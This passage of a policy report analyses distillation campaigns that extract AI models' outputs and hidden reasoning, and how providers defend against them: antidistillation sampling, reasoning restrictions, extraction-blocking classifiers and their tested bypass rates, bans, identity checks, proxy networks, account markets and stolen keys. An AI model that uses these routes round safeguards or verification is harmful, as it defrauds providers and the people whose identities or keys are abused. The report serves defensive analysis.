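Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, propose a way to spoil a model's reasoning as training material while keeping the model useful. A language model writes by choosing each next token from a list of probabilities. The provider doesn't know what the extractor's model looks like, so the method uses a small stand-in model. It makes a second copy of the stand-in that is slightly worse at the tasks in question, then compares how likely the two copies consider each possible token. If the worse copy likes a token more, training on that token should push a student model in the wrong direction.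 The method adds this difference to the ordinary score:

score = log p(token) / τ + λ × [log p_worse(token) − log p_stand-in(token)] / ε

Here p is the probability under the provider's own model, τ controls how varied that model's writing is, and ε is the size of the change that made the second copy worse. The weight λ sets how strongly the provider favours tokens that harm the student. At λ = 0 nothing changes. A higher λ harms the student more, but the provider's own model also makes more mistakes.

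If a provider degrades answers for a suspected extractor and the suspicion is wrong, it harms an honest customer. A company that loses its account knows it and can appeal or switch providers, but one that receives slightly worse code may ship the bug and will probably blame itself or the model. Altering only the reasoning, and not the final answer, limits the harm, but some customers read the reasoning to check the answer. When extractors are rare, most flagged accounts can be innocent, so degrading answers for every flagged account could mostly affect honest customers. If the practice became known, any customer who got a bad answer could suspect that it was deliberate.

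The secrecy may not last either. The agencies report that the campaigns use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. If the model normally answers 90% of certain test questions correctly and the altered version answers 80%, about 70 questions are enough to detect the drop four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the altered version drops only to 89%, the same test needs about 5,700 questions. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged 667 exchanges each, so an operator could run the first test on a typical account but would have to pool results from many accounts to run the second. A change small enough to escape notice may also be too small to spoil much training data, unless a method such as antidistillation sampling can spoil the data without making the change easier to notice.

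### Withholding the reasoning

Providers can return less information instead of false answers. Extractors most want the hidden reasoning, and the largest reported success against extraction concerns only that reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by extractors by around 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company counted "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which fell by a factor of 10 to 100 because of restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The figure therefore doesn't mean that extractors collect 90% fewer answers.

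许 describes three layers of defence in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The first limits where a model's reasoning can be used. API accounts created after 31 August can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with the newest models, older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and for one model, only the organisation that made the request can use the reasoning. The second is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. The third discourages repeated attempts with tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

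Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to extraction, some within two hours of an attack, but it did not separately estimate the effect of these closures. Most of the published drop probably came from the restrictions, since they also work against extractors that Anthropic has not identified, although the limit on editing conversations covers only newer accounts. The size of the drop is uncertain because Anthropic can count the reasoning that extractors obtained only when it recognises both the extractor and the method. If a campaign switched to a method Anthropic doesn't recognise, extraction would appear to have fallen even if it had continued.

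OpenAI published comparable tests on 20 November. Attacking models with only the information available to an outside user tried to obtain the reasoning behind earlier answers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the safeguards. These are rates per attempt under test conditions, whereas Anthropic's figure is an estimate from real traffic.

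How much does an extractor lose without the reasoning? Both companies trained student models to find out:

| Test | Teacher's developer | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Anthropic | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | OpenAI | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro (cybersecurity) | OpenAI | 30.6% | 38.4% |

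OpenAI's figures are for students that could think at great length. When OpenAI limited them to about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed on ExploitBench, where the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the other scored 13.6%. Hiding the reasoning seems to lower the student's score by eight to ten points in the cases that favour the defender. That reduction is worth having, but the student that saw only summaries still solved more than 70% of the programming tasks, so an extractor who collects 99% less reasoning may still gain a great deal.

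### What the restrictions cost honest customers

These protections work without identifying extractors, so they also affect honest customers. Many of these customers' programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI discards the reasoning that follows any such change. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, or to use OpenAI's own compression function. Anthropic's limits also forced some developers to update their software.

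Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate at under 0.1% of requests. This is negligible for a person in a chat window. For a coding assistant that makes 200 requests to finish one task, a rate of exactly 0.1% would mean an 18% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent. They almost certainly aren't, because some customers' work resembles extraction more than others'. Most customers will never have a request wrongly blocked, while a few, such as researchers who study how models reason, will have many. OpenAI's document gives no false positive rate.

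Since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. An honest customer may therefore pay for requests blocked by mistake. A company that sends a million requests a month at five cents each would pay at most about $50 for these, out of a bill of $50,000.

The same charge can matter a lot to an extractor. If every attempt costs an illustrative five cents, including failures, each success costs about 9 cents at OpenAI's 54% success rate and $25 at its 0.2% rate. The charge also means extractors can no longer practice for free through failed attempts. This is much better designed than proof of work, because the cost falls mainly on those who keep triggering the safeguard.

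Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from extractors. According to 许, the company says other providers may not do the same because defence is expensive and extractors are paying customers, so doing nothing is easiest.

### Banning at once or in batches

An immediate ban helps the account's operator work out what triggered it. If an operator changes one detail on each of ten new accounts and the provider closes three of them within an hour, the operator can compare those three with the seven still open. Makers of online games have long faced this problem with developers of cheating software. Valve, for example, delays bans so that players who cheat can't easily work out which program, or which version of it, Valve detected.

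A defender who waits to act loses more data in the meantime. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, so a two-week delay at that pace would have let through about 9 million more.

Whether waiting helps depends on how quickly the operator can replace the accounts. Suppose a provider has found 100 accounts in a pool of 500, each sending 26 exchanges a day, and expects to find the other 400 within two weeks. If it waits, it lets through 36,400 exchanges that it could have stopped. When it then closes the whole pool, it stops 13,000 exchanges a day instead of 2,600. The extra 10,400 a day make up for the loss after three and a half days. If the operator can replace the accounts within hours, as some do, the provider never makes up for the loss. The only reason to wait is then to keep the detection signal secret, which helps only if the same signal will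 also catch the replacements.

Watching can also show defenders how an operation develops. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so could follow the operation from data collection to launch. Defenders can also compromise by cutting off the most valuable output immediately and closing the accounts later. The operator may notice the loss, but learns less from it if the same restriction applies to many customers.

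OpenAI closes linked accounts together, and says the number of closures rose sharply over the summer of 2026. Closing a whole cluster hides which account exposed the others, but a mistaken link can then close several legitimate accounts at once. On 8 November many users complained that their OpenAI accounts had vanished, some without an email. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected the complaints. Many came from people who had shared or resold access, but some said they had only used their own accounts, in one case just to read papers with the free version. OpenAI had not confirmed a mass ban or given a reason, and people who lose an account have a motive to claim innocence. The article also recalls a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" and restored with an apology eleven days later, which would be a long interruption for a business whose product runs on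 the model.

Appeals give only a rough idea of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) puts the number at 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded. These totals cover every kind of violation, and most of the bans probably have nothing to do with extraction.

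The successful appeals were 10.5% of all appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because an extractor with 10,000 accounts has little reason to appeal and an honest user may leave instead of appealing. Still, 42,000 wrong bans are enough to require a working appeals process, with staff who can see the evidence and restore an account within hours.

### Charging crawlers and taking deposits

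Websites have started to charge crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a service called pay per crawl, which lets a site's owner set a price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives the response code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, and can repeat the request with a header that accepts it. Cloudflare then collects the money for the owner. Crawlers have to prove their identity with a cryptographic signature, so the system charges only those willing to identify themselves. The site still has to detect crawlers that pose as people.

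Charging for requests does little to stop extraction, because model providers already do it and extractors pay the listed price for answers that are worth more to them. A provider that sells answers below that price can at least end the discount. In the earlier example of a $20 subscription that yields $400 of answers at the listed price, billing by the token would make extraction 20 times as expensive. It would do the same to an honest programmer who runs a coding assistant all night, and these subscriptions are meant to attract such customers.

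A deposit would separate the two groups better, because an extractor needs many accounts and a normal customer needs one. Suppose each new account required a $200 deposit, which the provider would return after six months unless it had closed the account for extraction. An operator with 24,000 accounts would risk $4.8 million. If it made 16 million requests at 12.5 cents each, the answers would cost $2 million, so losing the deposits could more than triple its costs. An honest customer would lose about $5 in interest.

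The drawbacks are serious. Many students and small developers can't spare $200, and an operator who pays with stolen cards risks nothing. A wrongly banned customer would lose money as well as access, and the provider would profit from every ban, so someone independent would have to decide appeals. The closest existing systems are the usage tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise an account's limits once its spending reaches set amounts. The account gets answers for that money, so an extractor doesn't lose it unless the ban comes early.

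### Verifying customers

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its most capable models and features. A person had to submit a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted thousands of verified organisations at once would therefore need thousands of people willing to lend their documents. An operator who needed only a few hundred accounts could probably find enough people. The check takes honest customers minutes, but they have to hand over a passport or driving licence, and some don't have an accepted document.

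Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their rules since. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. By its February 2026 disclosure, it had also strengthened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. 机器之心 reports that from about 2 November 2026, OpenAI limited how many paid accounts could share one device or payment card.

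OpenAI's revised usage policy took effect on 20 November. It forbids customers to use the company's models or their output to build a competing model, for themselves or for someone else, whether by writing training data, setting tasks, grading answers or selecting data. Customers now need advance approval to run a service that connects third parties directly to OpenAI's models, but not to build the models into features of their own apps. It will be hard to decide which rule applies to a chat app that passes on its users' messages almost unchanged, and a reseller could easily describe itself as such an app.

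## Proxies, account markets and resellers

An operator who can't pass an identity check can pay someone else to pass it. Other sellers offer home internet connections, verified phone numbers and accounts that are several months old. Scrapers and fraudsters have relied on such suppliers for more than a decade, as well as on CAPTCHA-solving services that charge a fraction of a cent per puzzle. Most defences therefore work by raising an attacker's costs, and the prices in these markets show roughly how much each defence adds.

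### Home connections for rent

A residential proxy company sells access to other people's internet connections. The customer sends a request to the company's gateway, which passes it to a phone, computer or television box in someone's home, and that device contacts the website. The request appears to come from the household's IP address. If the website blocks that address, it also blocks the people who live there, and the customer's next request can come from another home.

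These companies need millions of devices, and they get many of them through software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code that app makers build into their products. *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (Fisher, 2026) quotes Google as calling these SDKs the key to any such network. Some people knowingly share their connection for money, but Google found that many others had never clearly agreed to share theirs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Disrupts Major Residential Proxy Network Linked to Global Cybercrime*. Cheap, unbranded TV boxes often come with the proxy software already installed.

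Mi, Feng and colleagues made the first large measurement of this trade in *Resident Evil* (2019). They bought access from five services, sent requests through them to servers they controlled, and recorded about 6 million source addresses in more than 230 countries and territories. The services claimed that the devices' owners had joined willingly, but many of the proxies appeared to run on hacked devices. The number of devices may have been much smaller than 6 million, because internet providers often give a household a new address. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a newer count of 20 million US connections by the Digital Citizens Alliance, an American advocacy group. That count may also overstate the number of devices, for the same reason.

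Most services that route traffic through home connections charge by the gigabyte, with advertised prices in 2025 of about $1 to $8 per gigabyte. At $4, a scraper pays 0.8 cents to load a 2-megabyte page with pictures. A long exchange of 25,000 tokens takes up only about 100 kilobytes, so at that size, sending all 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's February disclosure through these services would cost around $6,400. Even if technical overhead multiplied that several times, the expense would be small. A provider that refused all traffic from data centres would therefore barely raise a campaign's costs, and it would lock out many honest customers.

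### After the action against IPIDEA

On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it had acted against IPIDEA, a Chinese company behind more than a dozen proxy brands. In one week that month, more than 550 threat groups that Google tracks used IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Google took down the domains that controlled the network's devices and the domains that advertised the service. Dubois's *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the network would lose more than nine million devices.

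Much of the demand moved to NetNut, a competitor owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Benjamin Brundage of the proxy-tracking firm Synthient told Krebs (2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*) that NetNut became much more popular after the action. In June, three security firms linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million hacked devices. Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet. On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut.

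IPIDEA itself also survived, as a reseller. Google observed that proxy companies that lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors and reselling it, and that IPIDEA had been doing this for months. Its customers could keep using the same brand while the devices behind it changed. The seizure probably raised IPIDEA's costs, since it now had to pay for connections it used to control, but it is unclear how much of the increase it passed on to customers. Google concluded that lasting disruption would require action against several connected companies together.

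### Accounts, phone numbers and faces

The best experiment on an account market is still the one in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, at a median price of about 4 cents each. They looked for patterns in how each seller registered accounts and used those patterns to find several million more, 95% of which Twitter then disabled.

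The researchers immediately placed new orders with ten of the largest sellers. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% no longer worked, and one seller complained that everyone's stock was gone. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54% did not work. The sellers had recovered because they could still register new accounts after Twitter closed their existing ones. A model provider that closes a reseller's whole pool should expect a similar recovery unless it keeps buying samples and updating its detection patterns.

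A phone check should make accounts more expensive, because each account needs a number that can receive a code. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas et al., 2014) found that sellers of Google accounts avoided much of this cost by using free internet phone numbers. The price of a phone-verified account fell by 30% to 40%, until Google began to penalise the phone carriers that sellers abused most.

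The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the price of verifying a fake account by text message on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian number, 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British number and 8 cents with a Russian number. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by 12% and 15% in the month before national elections. Those apps show users' phone numbers, so anyone trying to influence voters needs local ones. Prices for Facebook and Instagram accounts did not rise in the same way, because an account verified with a cheap foreign number works just as well there. Similarly, if a model provider accepts numbers from any supported country, someone opening fake accounts has to pay only the price in the cheapest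 of those countries.

SIM farms make these prices possible. They are racks of equipment that hold thousands of SIM cards and receive the codes. In October 2025 European police shut one down in Latvia and seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 active cards. Europol said customers had used the service to create more than 49 million accounts. The fraud-prevention company Castle examined text messages sent to temporary numbers and found codes for Claude, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Poe (*How bots and fraudsters exploit free tiers in AI SaaS*).

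Stronger checks cost more to defeat. In April 2026 Anthropic began to ask some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian) reports that some sellers forge the documents and faces with AI, while others recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check themselves. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles the creator of OnlyFake, a website that let anyone generate realistic fake IDs. For recruited people, the closest price Qian gives is from Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to confirm that each user is a different person. Black-market traders sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If a verified identity for a model account costs about the same, a determined buyer can still get one, but for over 100 times the price of an American phone code. Much of the harm falls on the people who sell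 their identity, since a buyer can reuse a face to open bank accounts in their name.

### Ad fraud before and after 3ve

Takedowns of ad-fraud networks followed much the same course as those in the proxy trade. The 3ve operation infected about 1.7 million computers and had them load ads in hidden browsers, often on counterfeits of real websites. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and the security firm White Ops, put its peak at 3 to 12 billion ad requests a day. Investigators from many companies had watched it quietly for more than a year. In late 2018 the FBI and its partners took over the domains and servers that ran the network, and its traffic fell almost to zero within 18 hours. US prosecutors charged eight men over 3ve and an earlier scheme, and one of them later received a ten-year prison sentence.

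The takedown stopped that group but only interrupted the ad-fraud trade. In 2022 HUMAN, formerly White Ops, found an operation called VASTFLUX that hid stacks of invisible video ads inside phone apps. It peaked at 12 billion requests a day, equal to the highest estimate for 3ve, and needed no infected computers. Since then the ad-fraud and proxy trades have begun to share equipment. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. The operators used the botnet both to fake ad views and to sell access to home internet connections.

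### The trade in model access

The market for access to AI models has a similar structure. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes four layers. Merchants sell payment cards and bulk-registered accounts. Pool operators combine hundreds of accounts behind one interface and switch to another account when a provider closes one. Transfer stations add billing and customer support and resell the access. The fourth layer is the buyers, who are mostly developers and small companies but include some who want training data. Few participants run the whole chain, according to Qian, so when a provider shuts down one transfer station, the station's suppliers and customers can move to another. The largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has completed over 50,000 transactions, according to CNAS.

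One large transfer station, CloseAI, lists "ban cost" among its operating expenses and covers the loss of closed accounts through its prices. This also helps any laboratory among its customers, because all customers share the cost. In the earlier example of a reseller whose biggest customer buys 40% of the traffic, that customer's requests might cause nearly all of the bans, but it would pay only about 40% of the cost of replacing the accounts.

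The prices are remarkably low:

| Who reports it | What buyers get | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | Claude through a typical transfer station | 10% to 30% |
| Lenhard | Median price at the ten cheapest of 49 relays | 2% to 6% |
| Dekker | Claude through pooled free accounts | 6% |
| Okta | AI subscriptions on the grey market | 10% to 30% |

The last two come from Dekker's *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (2026) and Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Dekker, a security researcher, studied software that creates free Amazon accounts in bulk. The accounts come with limited use of Claude through Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The software forges the device and behaviour data that Amazon collects at sign-up, so it needs no real browser. Mentions of such accounts in the Chinese-language sales channels that Dekker followed grew from a few hundred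 a month in spring 2026 to tens of thousands by midsummer, and sellers openly advertised the access as suitable for distillation. Dekker notes that the random values in the forged data can help defenders recognise it. That agrees with what Venugopalan and colleagues found when they searched bot traffic for impossible combinations of traits.

Qian gives three explanations, which Chinese developers call "one fish, three meals", for how resellers can sell access at a tenth of its price. Resellers get their supply cheaply, by collecting free credit, splitting one flat-rate subscription among many users, or using stolen cards. They also pass requests to a weaker model and label the answers as Claude's or Gemini's. Finally, they may keep the prompts and answers and sell them as training data. Several developers told Qian that this last business provides the real profit, though Qian could not verify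 that resellers do it systematically. If they do, a laboratory could buy a collection of Claude's answers without sending any requests itself.

Cheating by resellers makes the market less useful to extractors. Researchers at the German security institute CISPA audited 17 of these services. On a medical test, access sold as Gemini 2.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, while the official API answered almost 84%. A buyer could usually detect a difference that large with about ten test questions. But an operator who swaps models on only one request in twenty would be much harder to catch, and the buyer would train on answers from the wrong model. Laboratories that care about quality therefore have a reason to run their own accounts or pay more for a reseller they trust.

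Start-up credits are a more valuable target than free trials. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000, and that one grey-market seller claims to supply unlimited tokens from such credits. At the earlier illustrative price of 12.5 cents per exchange, $100,000 pays for 800,000 exchanges. Twenty grants of that size would have covered the February total, so a provider gains far more from checking each start-up carefully than from spending the same effort on trial accounts. Okta also logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts at an AI video company in one month from only 251 addresses, over 400 per address, so a simple velocity rule would evidently still stop some suppliers.

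### Stolen keys

Some resellers use stolen API keys and cloud credentials instead of registering accounts, and the companies they were stolen from receive the bill. Security researchers first described this practice, called LLMjacking, in May 2024, and the cloud security firm Sysdig has since watched it develop into an organised market. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) draws on cases that Google's incident responders handled. According to its figures, as relayed in David's *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and some lost up to $1 million before they cut off the access. Jet Night, a service that Google believes runs on stolen keys, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month.

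One thief used a stolen account to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Thirty-two thefts of that size would have matched the 16 million exchanges made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A stolen account also passes most identity checks, because it belongs to a real company with a payment history.

But stolen keys are easier to detect than other routes. The account has a record of normal use, so a jump from a few hundred calls a day to 60,000 an hour stands out. In several cases the victim had never switched on the AI service, which makes the first call suspicious. The victim also eventually sees the bill and complains. Like a chargeback, the complaint gives the provider a reliable label for theft, but it doesn't show whether the buyer was training a model.

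### What an exchange costs the extractor

These prices make it possible to estimate how much a defence hurts. An extractor's cost per exchange is

c = p + a/n

Here p is the price of the usage itself, a is the cost of obtaining one account, and n is the number of exchanges the account delivers before the provider closes it.

In the February campaigns, n averaged 667 exchanges per account. If a new check added $5 to the cost of each account, 24,000 accounts would cost $120,000 more. That is 0.75 cents per exchange, which would add 6% to a usage price of 12.5 cents.

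An extra $120,000 would not deter a laboratory that can afford to train a large model. The data's value is unknown, but the expense is small compared with related costs. It is about 2% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training its V3 model, a figure that the NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Paying people for similar data would cost far more. If a specialist needs half an hour at $40 an hour to write one good answer, replacing only 1% of the 16 million exchanges would cost $3.2 million.

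Faster bans change the result more, because the extractor has to buy a new account each time:

| Exchanges before the ban | Accounts needed for 16 million exchanges | Cost per exchange if an account costs 30 cents | If it costs $5 | If it costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | 24,000 | 12.5 cents | 13.3 cents | 20 cents |
| 100 | 160,000 | 12.8 cents | 17.5 cents | 62.5 cents |
| 20 | 800,000 | 14 cents | 37.5 cents | $2.63 |
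| 5 | 3.2 million | 18.5 cents | $1.13 | $10.13 |

With 30-cent accounts, even a ban after five exchanges raises the cost of extraction by less than half. With $50 accounts, a ban after 100 exchanges makes extraction five times as expensive. Halving n has the same effect on the extractor as doubling a, so a provider can combine a moderate check with moderately fast bans. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that private defences leave extractors' incentives unchanged. The table supports this in its top row but contradicts it in the lower right.

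Buying another account is profitable for an extractor only if n, the number of exchanges the account completes before it is banned, exceeds a/(v − p), where a is the price of the account, v is the value of each exchange to the extractor and p is the price of each exchange. If an exchange is worth 25 cents and costs 12.5 cents, the threshold for a $5 account is 40 exchanges. An account that sends 26 a day reaches it on the second day, when the provider still knows little about the customer, and banning accounts that early means more wrong bans. A $50 account raises the threshold to 400 exchanges, which gives the provider about two weeks to gather evidence, but whatever check raised the price also burdens every honest new customer.

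The model treats a as fixed, but a campaign that suddenly needs 800,000 accounts might exhaust the sellers' stock and push up the price. An operator running 640,000 exchanges a day, as the Alibaba-linked campaign did, would need about 960 new accounts a day if each account were banned after 667 exchanges, and 32,000 if each were banned after 20. The Latvian SIM farm's 49 million accounts suggest that the supply of phone numbers alone might not limit an operator, though the supply of verified identities probably would.

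With free credit, opening new accounts can cost an extractor less than paying the official price. If an account costs 30 cents to create and comes with $5 of free usage, the extractor pays 6% of the official price. To raise that price through detection, the provider would have to close the account before it used up the credit, which covers 40 exchanges at 12.5 cents each. Reducing the credit to $1 would raise the extractor's price to 30% without any detection, but it would also give honest newcomers a shorter trial.

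Resale also makes the cost of each account more important. A laboratory that buys exchanges at 6% of an honest customer's price of 12.5 cents pays 0.75 cents each. If the reseller's accounts also last for 667 exchanges, passing on an extra $5 per account would double its price to 1.5 cents. That is still 88% less than an honest customer pays, so the reseller would keep its customers unless the provider also removed the cheap supply.

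### Which defences raised costs for good

A message on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates domain names, describes how criminals got around one registrar's limits. The registrar first allowed new customers 100 domains a day, then 10, then 1. The criminals responded by opening accounts in bulk, with different details for each. When they noticed that established customers had no limit, they began hijacking those customers' accounts, usually with leaked passwords. The registrar lost around $300,000 in registrations and annoyed its honest customers.

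In the other case, the company Freenom stopped supplying free domains in early 2023. Spamhaus, which tracks online abuse, saw the share of abused domains with generic endings such as .com rise from 61% to 71%, as abusers left the country endings that Freenom had given away. Nearly all the new entries on Spamhaus's list of generic endings were heavily discounted. Abusers had moved to the next cheapest domains, but now had to pay for each one.

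Account sellers also recover from lawsuits. According to Okta, Storm-1152 sold 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts before Microsoft disrupted it, then re-formed, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024.

| Defence | Response | Effect on the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter disables millions of accounts for sale (2013) | Sellers register new ones | Large loss of stock, but nearly half of purchases worked after two weeks |
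| Google penalises abused phone carriers (2014) | Sellers need other numbers | Ended a price fall of 30–40% |
| A registrar limits new customers to one domain a day | Bulk accounts, then hijacked old ones | Rose briefly, then fell back |
| The FBI and partners dismantle 3ve (2018) | Other groups use phone apps and TV boxes | Ruinous for the group, little lasting effect on the trade |
| Freenom's free domains disappear (2023) | Abusers buy discounted domains | From nothing to a small price for each domain |
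| Microsoft disrupts Storm-1152 | The group re-forms | Temporary loss of income |
| Google seizes IPIDEA's domains (2026) | IPIDEA resells competitors' capacity | It must pay for connections it used to control |
| Anthropic restricts access by country and identity | Transfer stations and recruited identities | Up to tens of dollars per verified account, but resold usage stays below the official price |

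Defenders had the most lasting success when they withdrew a free resource or made every new account more expensive. The carrier penalties and the end of free domains kept working without anyone having to find individual criminals. Seizures caused larger losses, but only once, and a competitor or successor usually restored the supply within weeks or months.

Payments have been another weak point, because few companies can process them. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced junk email from the message to the purchase. Spammers could easily replace domains and servers, but a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the advertised medicines, software and imitation goods in the study. Transfer stations take their customers' money through Alipay and WeChat, where an American provider has no influence, but their suppliers need cards that pass Western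 billing checks. If a few card issuers served most of the closed accounts, refusing those issuers would be harder to get around than blocking addresses, though it would also turn away honest customers with the same cards.

Account sellers also can't supply output that the provider never returns, so the restrictions on hidden reasoning apply equally to a 30-cent account and a stolen corporate one. But if someone finds a way around those restrictions, a reseller could offer it to every customer.

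## Shared signals, liability rules and lawsuits

A reseller that loses its accounts at one model provider can send its customers' requests to another, and neither provider sees the whole move. Card companies and advertisers each had similar gaps in what they could see, and they closed some of them with shared records and rules about who pays for fraud, while website owners have mostly gone to court.

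### One card at many shops

When a shop takes a card payment, the request travels from the shop's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The network therefore handles the card's payments at other shops too, which the shop has no record of. If a card is used in a shop in Ohio and ten minutes later in a shop in Madrid, each payment may look normal to the shop that takes it, but nobody could have made both in person.

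The wider view also helps banks find where thieves got the cards. Suppose 300 cardholders report fraud in one week, and 240 of them ate at the same restaurant in March. Thieves probably copied the cards there, so the banks can replace the other diners' cards before anyone misuses them. Investigators call the restaurant the common point of purchase. Model providers could look for a common supplier in the same way, such as a card issuer or sign-up route that keeps appearing in several providers' records of banned accounts.

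Banks share their decisions too. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH, to which a bank must add any merchant it drops for fraud or excessive chargebacks. Other banks check the list before they accept a new merchant. An entry normally lasts five years, and usually only the bank that made it can remove it sooner. This stops a dishonest merchant from simply moving to another bank, but a merchant listed by mistake may find that no bank will accept it.

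### Moving the loss to whoever skipped the check

Until October 2015, an American bank usually bore the loss when a thief paid in a shop with a counterfeit copy of one of its cards. Chip readers would have stopped most of this fraud, but the shop had to buy the reader and the bank got most of the benefit. The card networks then changed the rule so that the shop's side paid for counterfeit fraud if the card had a chip and the shop could read only the magnetic stripe.

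Visa reported that by late 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at American shops that had switched to chips. But thieves still had stolen card numbers, and a chip doesn't protect a payment made online. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) compares the two kinds of card fraud around the time of the change:

| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
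| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Online, by phone or by post | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Britain had a similar experience a decade earlier. According to the banking industry's figures, fraud by internet, phone and post rose from £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008, while shops and customers were getting used to chips and PINs. Total card fraud rose from £505 million to £610 million over the same four years, then fell to £440 million in 2009. Online shopping grew quickly in both countries, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Still, the rule protected shops better than it reduced fraud overall.

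If an online shop asks a card's issuer to verify the buyer, for example with a code sent to a phone, the issuer generally bears any fraud loss instead of the shop. European law now requires two-factor checks for many online payments. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that the share of card payments lost to fraud was ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. A gap that large suggests that thieves prefer places without the check, although payments abroad are also riskier for other reasons.

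Model access has the same mismatch between who can prevent the loss and who suffers it. A developer loses if a rival copies its model, but a cloud company that serves the model still gets paid. CNAS points out that the large cloud companies also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and that complicated contracts can leave it unclear who should stop an extraction campaign.

A contract could shift the loss from the developer to the cloud company. Suppose the cloud company earns $400,000 in commission on $2 million of extraction traffic, which it could have prevented by spending $200,000 on checking its customers' identities. Without a liability rule, the checks would leave it $600,000 worse off, because it would pay for them and lose the commission. If it had to pay the developer $2 million for extraction through unchecked accounts, it would lose $1.6 million by skipping the checks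 and only $200,000 by doing them.

Card networks can apply their rule because a chargeback reveals the fraud and the payment record shows whether the shop read the chip. Extraction doesn't lead to a chargeback, but a contract could make the cloud company liable when a test purchase shows that one of its accounts is being used to resell access and the company never checked the account's owner. The company might then turn away honest customers who are hard to verify, such as a start-up in a country with poor company records, because it would be liable for wrongly accepting a customer but not for wrongly refusing one.

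### Public lists of authorised sellers

Advertisers often buy space through automated exchanges and have to trust the seller about which website the ad will appear on. In 2017 the *Financial Times* found sellers on 10 display-ad exchanges and 15 video-ad exchanges offering space on its website that they didn't have. It valued this fake ad space at about £1 million a month.

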